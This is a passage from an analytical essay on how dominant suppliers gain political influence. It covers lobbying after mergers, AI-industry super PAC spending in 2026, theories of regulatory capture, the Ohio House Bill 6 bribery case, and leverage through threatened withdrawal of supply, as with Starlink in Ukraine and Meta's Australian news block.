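So Zingales's loop operates in this model, but it has a limit. Officials and the supplier both gain from a monopoly that needs political help, but the officials lose if it stops needing that help. As an example of official protection, Sugaya cites the American government's 1913 settlement with AT&T, which in effect created a state-sponsored telephone monopoly that lasted about 70 years (reported in Simmons 2023).

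The limit disappears in a variant of the model where a firm that is shut out for long enough leaves the market for good. The leader then becomes a monopolist with excellent technology and no longer needs the policymaker's favor. This is closer to the position of someone who owns the only well. But the policymaker in the model can only set the standard. A real government can also cap the price of water, tax the owner or take the well, so even an owner without rivals has good reason to keep officials friendly.

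### Do firms lobby more when they merge?

Cowgill and colleagues tested the link between concentration and lobbying among American companies from 1999 to 2017. A merged firm usually spends more than either of its parts did, so they treated companies that later merged as one unit for the whole period. For example, if one company spends $300,000 on lobbying every half-year and another spends $100,000, they count as a single unit spending $400,000 even before the merger. This grouped more than 15,000 companies into about 12,000 units.

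Companies choose when to merge, and whatever leads them to merge might also lead them to lobby. To try to get around this, the economists first compared units before and after mergers with units that had not merged, allowing for revenue and industry trends. Then, because mergers come in waves across the whole economy, they compared companies whose existing characteristics made them more or less exposed to a wave.

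Both methods produced similar estimates. After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 percent. The chance that a company had set up its first lobbying office of its own rose by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Only 8 percent of companies lobbied at all at the start of the period. Once a company had its own office, it lobbied in 87 percent of the remaining half-years. The increases were larger when the merging companies were large or in the same industry, as the theory predicts. Contributions to candidates rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and in some versions of the analysis that increase could have been due to chance.

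The explanation that companies were lobbying to get the merger approved did not fit the evidence, because spending did not rise much beforehand. Nor did the explanation that a bigger company attracts political attacks and has to defend itself, because a measure of political risk based on what executives discussed with investors showed no increase.

This is good evidence that concentration leads to more lobbying. It is consistent with a 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, who found no strong relationship across industries between the concentration of business and the concentration of lobbying spending, because an industry's total can rise without the biggest firms contributing a larger share. But most of these mergers came nowhere near creating a sole supplier, and Cowgill and colleagues measured what companies spent, not whether they got what they wanted. An extra $360,000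 a year on lobbying is also a very small expense for a large company.

### Why so little money?

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1972 that if money buys policy worth hundreds of billions of dollars, companies should spend far more on politics than they do. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updates the figures. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. Sugar producers gave $192,000 in 1985. By one estimate, that money saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

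American companies would have given more if those returns were real. Of the 500 largest, 40 percent had no political action committee (PAC), the legal channel for such gifts. The average PAC gift was $1,700, though the law allowed a PAC to give a candidate $10,000 per election cycle.

Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. The remaining results are hard to trust because groups like to give to politicians who already agree with them. To address this, the researchers compared each House member's voting record over time, using votes that mattered to the US Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994. Members did not vote with business more often when they received more business money.

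"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that most political giving is a kind of consumption, like giving to charity. About 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each around the 2000 election, mostly because they cared about politics. A politician who can raise money from all of them doesn't depend much on any one company. In Richard Emerson's terms, even the owner of the town's only well is just one of many suppliers of campaign money.

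Counting lobbying makes the puzzle smaller but does not remove it. Ansolabehere and colleagues themselves point out that interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying in 1997–98 as they gave through PACs. Yet Google spent only $16 million on lobbying in 2014, out of revenue of $80 billion. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) adds channels that are harder to count, including gifts to charity, personal connections, money from undisclosed donors and the mobilisation of employees.

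An interest group can also gain influence by threatening to spend money. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models a group that threatens to fund a candidate's opponent. A group with $1 million could tell each of fifty candidates that it will give the money to the other side unless the candidate supports its bill. If all fifty agree, the group gets fifty supporters and keeps its million. Visible contributions therefore reflect only a small part of the group's influence. Zingales makes a similar argument about the Mafia, whose power nobody would measure by the bribes it pays. He also thinks companies often win while spending little because the public is so badly organised. He would judge their power by results, such as the repeated extension of copyright when Mickey Mouse was about to lose protection.

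These replies are hard to test because a company might spend very little either because nobody dares to cross it or because nobody listens to it. Results are a better guide, but a company can favor a law that would have passed anyway. The voting studies cover only the final vote, and a lobbyist may help a client more by getting a clause into a bill or keeping a bill from reaching a vote.

The 2003 figures are also partly out of date because they predate super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. The Supreme Court opened the way to these committees in 2010 with its decision in *Citizens United*. A few very rich donors can now give more than thousands of small ones, as people in the AI industry did in 2026.

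### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Before the congressional elections of November 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to political groups that do not disclose their donors. This total includes money from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. It comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on election spending.

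Two networks drew most of the attention. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. It wanted light regulation and a single national law to override state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

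The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, based on federal filings, or 42 percent of everything the two networks spent in primaries.

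Bores came second, so Leading the Future had defeated its target, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First had outspent its rival by almost two to one and lost. It's difficult to see what either side got for its money, unless the race deterred other state legislators from regulating AI. That would fit Chamon and Kaplan's iceberg theory. Leading the Future's strategy copied that of the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a huge fund in 2024 to punish its critics and reward its friends.

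By autumn the networks had become more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs, and AI money had started to look like a liability for candidates who received it. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to *Fortune*'s tally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

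These defeats show that a very large budget can't reliably win elections on a subject that voters have noticed and dislike, but they don't show that the money had no effect. Nobody knows how Graham would have done without it, and Republicans may have lost close races for reasons unrelated to AI. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it was very unlikely to change the result. A donor who does that is probably hoping for a hearing from people who will be in Congress anyway, so any return would show up in what Congress does about state AI laws. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry had already received clear returns from its earlier giving to Donald Trump's incoming administration, though most of that influence would not show up in election results.

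We can learn even less from the episode about what a *sole* supplier could buy. The AI companies were competitors, and they funded opposing sides of the question that mattered most to them. Cowgill and colleagues would expect a merger to reduce lobbying in this case, since the merged company would have no rival's spending to counter. If one company had controlled advanced AI in 2026, nobody with a comparable fortune and a stake in the industry would have funded the other side in the Bores race. The company would still have had to deal with voters, who rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night in November.

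## How does a supplier capture the officials who regulate it?

The AI companies' worst defeats in 2026 came on a subject that voters had noticed. But hardly anyone follows the hearings where a state commission decides what an electricity company may charge for the use of its wires. A supplier that voters dislike may still be able to capture the few officials in charge, because they hear from it constantly and almost never hear from its customers.

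### Why an industry might want a regulator

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the American economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation. The state can tax, forbid and command, which no company can lawfully do, so almost every industry has something to gain from the state's help. Stigler listed four favours an industry might want: money, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes, and fixed prices.

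Stigler noticed that powerful industries usually ask for something other than money, even though money looks like the simplest of these favors. Quotas on imported oil were costing American consumers about $5 billion a year, and the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but new refineries would have opened to claim a share of it. An industry prefers cash only when new firms can't easily join it. By that reasoning, a sole supplier can ask for money because it has nobody to share it with.

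Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on truck weights. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the roads were better, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways more openly, letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains.

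This is a correlation across 48 states, and the farmers' success shows that railways weren't the only group with influence. In Stigler's second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. His most famous sentence, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", is much bolder than these findings. A critic in ProMarket who argues that Stigler overclaimed cites it as the main evidence.

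### Why the industry doesn't get everything

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman amended the theory of regulatory capture. In his version, the regulator wants political support, and consumers can provide some of it, so the regulator gives the industry less than it would like.

Return to the town with one well. Suppose water costs nothing to draw, and at a price of p the households buy 10 − p units. The owner makes the most money at a price of 5, where the profit is 25. Raising the price from 4.9 to 5 adds only 0.01 to that profit but costs the households about 0.5. A regulator who cares at all about the households will therefore stop somewhere below 5, because the last step costs so much goodwill for so little gain. If the regulator counts a unit of the owner's profit as worth w units of the households' gain, the best price is

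10(w − 1) ÷ (2w − 1)

When w is 1, the households get their water at cost. The price is 3.3 when w is 2, and 4.7 when w is 10.

Capture in this model is a matter of degree, and the price alone is a poor guide to it. A regulator who keeps the price well under 5 may still be doing the owner a large favour. Even an owner who already has a monopoly has a reason to influence the regulator. Regulation will probably lower his price, so money spent on campaigns or on the regulator is well spent if it raises w.

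Peltzman later pointed out that a rule can help both the public and big firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of the American banking reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer but cost so much to follow that many small banks left the business.

### The regulator who has to ask the company

Stigler and Peltzman said little about how a regulator finds out what a fair price would be. In 1991, the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a theory of capture centred on this question. Their theory involves a legislature, an agency and a company.

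Here is their argument with invented numbers. The legislature knows that a service costs the company either 60 or 100 to provide, but not which. If it allows only 60, a company with costs of 100 will close. So it allows 100, and a company with costs of 60 keeps the extra 40. The agency's job is to find out the true cost, and sometimes it finds proof that the cost is 60. The agency can't forge such proof, but it can hide it, and the company would pay the agency up to 40 to do so.

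To guard against bribery, the legislature can pay the agency a bonus for handing over such proof. The bonus can be less than 40, because a favour that has to stay secret is worth less to the official than it costs the company. If a job offer that costs the company 40 is worth only 20 to the official, a bonus of 20 is enough. The legislature can also repay the company for more of its actual costs, so that a low-cost producer gains less by passing for a high-cost one and has less reason to bribe officials. But then the company also has less reason to keep its costs down, and the public pays for some waste.

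The agency's job would be far easier if it could compare the supplier with others. Suppose three towns have similar wells, each with a different owner, and the regulator pays each owner the average of what the other two spend. If the other two spend 60 and 62, the third gets 61, whatever he says his own costs are. The economist Andrei Shleifer worked out this method, called yardstick competition, in 1985. It works unless the owners agree to lie about their costs or their wells are too different to compare.

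When a resource has only one supplier anywhere, that supplier's accounts are nearly all the evidence a regulator has. Local monopolies are less of a problem because a regulator can compare, for example, one electricity company's network with that of the company next door. A sole supplier of a new technology may also employ most of the people who understand it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a law article on AI and other new technologies, Dickinson (2026) observes that agencies without the expertise to regulate such technologies have to ask the regulated industry for guidance. He would rather rely on old general rules, such as liability for harm. Courts applying those rules would know just as little, but they can order a company to produce its documents.

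### Jobs, outlook, bribes and threats

An official who hopes to work for the company has a reason to go easy on it. That hope could also make the official stricter, since a company may want to hire the toughest and best-informed official it has faced. A sole supplier has an advantage here too, because it may be the only private employer with much use for what the official knows.

The best evidence on the value of such connections comes from lobbyists. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress. When a senator left office, his or her former aides' lobbying revenue fell by 24 percent on average, although they knew as much as before about how Congress works and had lost only the connection. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had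 been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

So clients were paying partly for access to a particular person and partly for other things, because about three-quarters of the revenue remained. The study measures what clients will pay for a connection, which may be more than the connection is worth, and it covers Congress rather than regulatory agencies.

Officials may also come to share the company's views without anyone offering them anything. In 2014 the legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture and suggested that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, look up to or know socially. This is plausible but very hard to test, because an official who agrees with the company may simply have found its arguments better.

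Bribery and threats are clearer cases of capture. *Plata o Plomo?* (2006), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, puts both into one model. The title means "silver or lead", the choice that Colombian drug traffickers gave officials. Suppose an official would want 50 to grant a favour. If the company can also do the official 30 worth of harm for refusing, a bribe of 20 is enough. The harm could be violence, a lawsuit or a smear campaign. As with a threat to fund a candidate's opponent, the company spends almost nothing if the threat works, because it doesn't have to carry it out. Threats also make public office less attractive, so able people with other choices stay away, and the public gets worse officials even where no one takes a bribe. A threat to stop supply is similar, but carrying it out would also harm the public.

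### Ohio's House Bill 6

FirstEnergy, based in Akron, Ohio, owns local electricity networks that have no competitors and whose prices the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) regulates. A FirstEnergy subsidiary ran two nuclear plants that sold power in a competitive market and were losing money. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in March 2018.

FirstEnergy admitted in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) that it and its subsidiary paid more than $59 million between 2017 and March 2020 to Generation Now, a non-profit group controlled by the politician Larry Householder. Such groups don't have to name their donors. According to the Sixth Circuit's 2025 appeal ruling, *United States v. Householder*, Householder had the group set up on FirstEnergy's advice, and one of his aides said that the money "wouldn't be traced back" to the company.

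The early payments helped Householder's chosen candidates win seats in the state House, which elected him speaker in January 2019. Three earlier bills to rescue the plants had failed. In April he introduced House Bill 6 to rescue them, and it became law in July. More than $53 million of the money came between April and October 2019 and was meant to help pass the bill and then stop opponents from putting its repeal to a public vote. Fortune (2024) reports that the authorities put the cost of the campaign against that vote at $38 million.

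The law gave FirstEnergy much of what Stigler said an industry would want:

- The nuclear plants were to get more than $1 billion in subsidies. This was cash, but no newcomer could build a nuclear plant in time to claim a share.
- The networks were to get a fixed amount of revenue from homes and businesses however much electricity they used. The law set the amount at the level of 2018, a year of high sales.
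- The law ended programmes that helped customers use less electricity, which is a substitute for buying it. FirstEnergy could go on collecting compensation for sales that those programmes had cost it.

It did not need the fourth favour, protection from new competitors, because its networks already had that.

The company also wanted help from the commission. Sam Randazzo was a lawyer for a group of large industrial electricity users, whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's. Between 2010 and January 2019, FirstEnergy paid more than $22 million to consulting companies he owned. In 2015 it agreed to increase those payments if his group dropped its opposition to a FirstEnergy pricing plan. Stigler had guessed that many politicians are lawyers because anyone can easily justify paying a lawyer.

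In December 2018, two FirstEnergy executives visited Randazzo at home and discussed the money left under his contract and his interest in becoming chairman of the commission. On January 2, 2019, FirstEnergy wired $4,333,333 to one of his companies. This covered payments scheduled through 2024, which FirstEnergy was not yet legally required to make. Weeks later, a filing in the subsidiary's bankruptcy showed that the subsidiary had paid Randazzo's company, and the executives thought he had lost his chance at the chairmanship. The nominating council still gave him the most votes, which one executive described to the other as a narrow escape.

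As chairman of the commission, Randazzo helped with House Bill 6. In November 2019, the commission cancelled a 2024 review of FirstEnergy's prices, which the company had expected to reduce its income. The cancellation also made the bill more valuable to FirstEnergy, because the revenue it guaranteed was to last at least until the next price review, which no longer had a date. In March 2020 an executive reported talk inside the commission about Randazzo: "does he work there or for us?"

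That same month, FirstEnergy gave Householder's group $2 million for a campaign to change legislators' term limits. This was the part of the affair that came closest to an attempt at lasting political control, because the change could have kept him as speaker for up to 16 more years.

### How it came out, and where the cases stand

The fight over repeal exposed the scheme. Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former head of the Ohio Republican Party, offered a repeal campaign worker $15,000 for inside information. The worker went to the FBI. News 5 Cleveland's *Federal appeals court upholds conviction of Householder in public corruption case* lists attempting to bribe an FBI informant among the grounds for Borges's conviction. Federal agents arrested Householder, Borges and three others in July 2020. Neither the commission nor any other state body had uncovered the payments.

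Householder is serving 20 years in prison, and Borges received five. Associated Press' *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker's and lobbyist's convictions* (2026) reports that the court rejected their appeals in April, leaving Householder to seek a presidential pardon. Two other defendants pleaded guilty and one died by suicide. FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty under the 2021 agreement, which put off its prosecution on condition that it cooperate and reform.

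The case of the regulator is less settled. Randazzo died by suicide while facing state and federal charges, so he was never tried. Ohio tried FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, over the $4.3 million payment, but the jury deadlocked in March 2026 after nine days of deliberation. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that both men faced new charges in June, while they were asking the judge to acquit them. One disputed question at the trial was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when the money arrived, since the governor had not yet appointed him. A former lieutenant governor testified that Jones and Dowling were still backing someone else for the job at that time.

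Legislators revoked the nuclear subsidy in 2021, but the law still cost electricity customers about half a billion dollars, some of it for two coal plants that the law also subsidised, according to Canary Media's *Supreme Court won't hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*. In November 2025 the commission ordered FirstEnergy's networks to pay $250.7 million. PUCO (2025) found that these monopoly networks had broken state law by using money collected from customers to support the loss-making, unregulated generating business. A settlement in January 2026 replaced those orders and will return about $280 million to customers, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *OCC Settlement Secures $280 million in Restitution for FirstEnergy Consumers* (2026).

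### What it takes to prove capture

People often allege capture when a regulator makes a decision they dislike. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone alleging capture should first state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

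It's hard to justify House Bill 6 as a whole on public-interest grounds. The nuclear subsidy by itself would fail the first test, because New York, Illinois and New Jersey had also subsidised nuclear plants, and keeping a source of low-carbon electricity is a reasonable aim. Some people also support guaranteed revenue in good faith, because a network company that earns the same whatever it sells has no reason to oppose energy saving. But the bill also subsidised coal plants, and it abolished the energy-saving programmes that are the usual reason for guaranteeing revenue.

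The evidence of intent is about as strong as it could be. FirstEnergy admitted paying Householder in return for official action, and a jury convicted him. The bill passed the House by 51 votes to 38, one more than the 50 it needed, so changing two votes would have been enough to decide the outcome. Householder argued that he had merely accepted campaign contributions, and his appeal asked whether a politician takes a bribe by accepting money while knowing that the donor expects action because of it (Householder, 2025). The courts let his conviction stand, but many lawful donors have similar expectations, and the amounts alone can't distinguish them from FirstEnergy.

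FirstEnergy's admission shows what the company was trying to buy at the commission, but it is weaker evidence of what Randazzo would have done without the money. He had only one vote in five, and in January 2020 all five commissioners approved FirstEnergy's application to collect its guaranteed revenue, although the commission's staff had wanted changes, according to an executive's message. Honest commissioners sometimes overrule their staff. They also sometimes cancel a price review because it looks unnecessary, which was the reason the commission gave for cancelling FirstEnergy's in November 2019. From the public record, the cancellation could have been an ordinary decision, but the private messages make it look bought, because Randazzo told an executive six days beforehand that the problem would be dealt with.

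Carpenter and Moss also require the pull towards industry to be consistent or repeated. Randazzo was chairman for about 19 months, and the commission later punished the company, ordering it to pay $250.7 million. That was less than half of the $544 million that the state's consumer advocate had asked for, which might suggest lingering sympathy for the company. But Commissioner Dennis Deters said in statements released with the orders that many of the proposed remedies were beyond the commission's powers (PUCO, 2025). The evidence that Randazzo was captured is much stronger than the evidence that the commission as a whole was.

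The Ohio case was also unusually easy to investigate, because the people involved paid by bank transfer and discussed the payments in text messages. An agency captured in the way Laffont and Tirole describe would keep quiet about something it had found, so investigators would have no decision to question.

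## Can a supplier escape oversight by threatening to stop supply?

FirstEnergy spent about $60 million to get the legislation it wanted in Ohio. A supplier whose users could not last a week without it might not need to spend anything, because officials may leave it alone without being asked if they believe that restraining it would lead to a stoppage.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that governments in market economies leave most production decisions to private companies and cannot order a company to build a factory. But voters blame the government when jobs disappear, so officials try to find out what companies want and give them much of it. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees it in the dealings between a social democratic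 government and Elon Musk in the German state of Brandenburg, where Musk's car company Tesla opened a factory.

A company can exert this kind of structural power without intending to. For example, if it cancels a factory because a new tax has made the factory unprofitable, it punishes the government for the tax.

Lindblom was writing about business as a whole. When thousands of companies each invest a little less, the result looks like an ordinary downturn. A sole supplier, such as the owner of the only well, can do more harm at will than an ordinary company, but it is also much easier to blame because everyone knows who cut off the supply.

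The political scientist David Vogel objected that business controlled investment just as fully in the early 1970s, when Congress passed strict laws on pollution and workplace safety, as in the 1980s, when business won far more often. Control of investment therefore cannot explain why business's political success changed. Part of the explanation is that structural power depends on what officials believe. British banks have long warned that higher capital requirements would reduce lending. After the 2008 crisis the authorities raised the requirements anyway, partly because the Bank of England had become better at judging such warnings and partly because the public was paying attention.

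### Threats and the evidence they leave

Suppose the town council is thinking of capping the price of water. The owner could threaten it openly, by writing that he will lock the well the day the cap takes effect. He could also imply a threat, by remarking to the mayor that the pump is wearing out and that a capped price might not pay for a new one. Or he could say nothing, and the councillors might still drop the idea because they fear he would lock the well.

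A supplier's open threat to cut off a town if the council caps its prices leaves evidence, such as a letter. An implied threat is harder to prove because the remark may have been honest, since pumps do wear out and price caps do discourage repairs. If councillors merely anticipate a stoppage, there may not even be a draft of the cap, because few people draft a measure they expect to abandon. Councillors give up earlier when the town's dependence is more obvious, so the strongest leverage leaves the least evidence. An owner who has to make open threats is probably facing a council that doubts he would stop supply.

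Woll (2016) found something similar in the bank rescues that followed the 2008 crisis. Differences in lobbying could not explain why some governments in Europe and the United States negotiated tougher terms than others. Banks did best where they failed to act together, which left the government to pay for stabilising the economy.

We would also expect a supplier with no power to stay silent and spend little on lobbying, so neither shows that a supplier has power. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) suggests that countries whose economies depend on technology companies may avoid strict oversight of AI for fear that the companies will move away. It gives the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7 percent of national income in 2024. That figure shows what Singapore's officials might be afraid of losing, but not that they have avoided strict oversight.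 It is more informative to compare governments that wanted the same thing from companies but had different amounts to lose.

### The bank that could refuse

Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke made such a comparison in 2014. In October 2008, the British and American governments each wanted all their large banks, including the healthy ones, to accept public capital so that investors would not single out the weak. In Washington, the Treasury summoned the heads of nine large banks, and all nine agreed that day, although some said they did not need the money. In London, HSBC refused, and the industry-wide plan collapsed.

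Culpepper and Reinke attribute this to where the banks earned their money. HSBC did most of its business outside Britain, so it depended little on the British state, in Richard Emerson's sense, and had relatively little to fear from annoying the authorities there. The healthy American banks earned most of their income at home and would need their regulators' goodwill for years. As a result, American taxpayers shared in the recovery of the strong banks, while the British government ended up with shares in the weak ones.

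The American terms were also more generous. The Treasury at first asked for 5 percent a year on its shares, while the British government asked for 12, so an American bank gave up less by agreeing. A single bank's refusal can't settle how much each factor mattered. But the argument gives a reason to ask how much of its business any supplier that threatens to withdraw could keep if the government retaliated.

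### Starlink over Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX rushed thousands of terminals there to replace communications that Russia had destroyed. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000, many of them from Poland, the United States and Germany. Ukrainian soldiers use them to fly drones, aim artillery and talk to one another.

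Losing the service appears to have disrupted Russian military operations. Russian troops had obtained terminals through third countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and by late 2025 were attaching them to drones that could hit targets 80 kilometres behind the front. In February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX blocked every terminal that was not on an approved list. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* quotes an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, who said that Russian units had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many places. He had reason to exaggerate, but Russian troops also complained of mass disruption.

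Ukraine had apparently already had a similar experience. In a Reuters investigation, carried in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), three people said that Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in around late September 2022. At least a hundred terminals went dark. A Ukrainian military official blamed the blackout for the failure to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, which Ukraine later recaptured. The three people believed that Musk feared a Russian nuclear response, a worry that some senior American officials shared. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* also quotes a promise Musk had posted four months before the report, that "Starlink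 will never turn off its terminals".

People often confuse this with another episode from the same month. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote in 2023 that Musk had switched off coverage near Crimea to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there to switch off, and that he had turned down a Ukrainian request to switch it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. The correction makes Musk's conduct look better, since breaking off a service is worse than declining to extend it, but it changes little about his power, because in both versions a foreign executive decided whether a country at war could carry out an operation. No one has reported that he asked for anything in return.

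In February 2025, the American government, rather than the supplier, reportedly used access to Starlink as leverage. Washington wanted rights to Ukraine's minerals, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had turned down its first proposal. According to three sources in Reuters' account, carried in Global News' *U.S. threatened to cut Ukraine’s Starlink access over minerals* (2025), American negotiators then raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off. One of them said that Ukraine was told to expect an imminent shutoff if there was no deal. The two countries signed an agreement in April, without the $500 billion that Trump had demanded as repayment for wartime aid. We can't tell how much the threat contributed, because the United States also paused weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing that spring.

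On October 13, 2026, terminals on Starshield, SpaceX's service for military users, began losing their connection when moving at high speed. This crippled Ukrainian attack and interceptor drones. In the 12 days before normal speeds returned, Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks, according to a letter from two senators published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). Zelenskyy reported new restrictions on November 12, which SpaceX denied.

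Nobody has established who gave the order in October, and the accounts conflict:

- Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that it came from within the White House, as The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports.
- The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk gave it. In the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026), both he and Trump were angry about Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries.
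- Musk said that the American military, and ultimately the president, set any limits on Starshield. He also accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of the commercial Starlink service by using it for offensive drone strikes.
- The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, suggested that SpaceX could impose limits on its own under its terms of service, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that decisions about access were up to the company.
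- Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon."

If the restrictions were meant to stop the attacks on refineries, they failed, at least at first. Zelenskyy was promising to renew the attacks by October 15, with the restrictions still in force. But confusion over who imposed the restrictions has helped whoever was responsible. When a company and a government can both restrict supply, each can blame the other, and an investigator has to find out who made the decision before anyone can be held to account.

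### Looking for another network

Ukraine and its allies had spent well over a year looking for a substitute for Starlink. In March 2025 the French company Eutelsat was discussing with the European Union how its OneWeb network could serve Ukraine, and said its equipment could be "deployed swiftly", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Reuters* (2025). OneWeb then had about 600 satellites to Starlink's 7,000. *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OneWeb still had just over 600, while SpaceX had more than 11,000.

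OneWeb's terminals, as well as its number of satellites, make it hard for Ukraine to replace Starlink. They can cost $10,000, and even the backpack model weighs about nine kilograms. *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes an independent consultant who said that switching networks would also mean replacing thousands of terminals, because Starlink's cannot connect to OneWeb. In the leverage formula, Ukraine's outside option is poor now and would take years to improve. The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia, which signed an agreement with Ukraine in October, expect to launch their first satellites in 2028. The European Union's planned network, IRIS², should start launching in 2029. *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a Canadian contract worth CA$2.3 billion for another rival to Starlink.

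Many of these satellites still have to be launched. A SpaceX rocket launched the first satellite of Ukraine's planned network on October 1, 2026, and Eutelsat was preparing to launch its next 32 on another. Europe has its own rockets, but they fly less often and cost more (Averre, 2026, *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*). A country that replaces a company's satellite service can therefore still depend on that company to launch the replacement.

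### The Dragon threat

Ukraine has no practical way to regulate SpaceX, but the American government licenses the company's launches and is one of its biggest customers. On June 5, 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

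If SpaceX had stopped flights of its crew spacecraft, NASA would have lost the only American spacecraft regularly carrying crews. Boeing's alternative had run into trouble on its first crewed flight a year earlier, so the remaining option was the Russian Soyuz. SpaceX could have lost federal contracts worth about $22 billion, along with the goodwill of the government, whose permission it needs to launch. Each side could hurt the other badly, and neither carried out its threat.

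NASA's lawyers felt obliged to consider whether Musk's post counted as notice that he was ending the contract, according to the investigation in *Daily Asian Age*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts after the quarrel and concluded that the government could not do without most of them. This is structural power in Lindblom's sense, because Musk had already taken back his words and the officials' own estimate of the harm that losing SpaceX would do protected the contracts.

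### Meta and the news

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has twice carried out a threat to withdraw part of its service because of a law. In February 2021, Australia's parliament was about to pass a law that could make large platforms pay news publishers, with an arbitrator choosing the price if the two sides could not agree. The company, then called Facebook, blocked news for Australian users. It also blocked pages belonging to health departments and emergency services, just before the country started vaccinating people against Covid-19.

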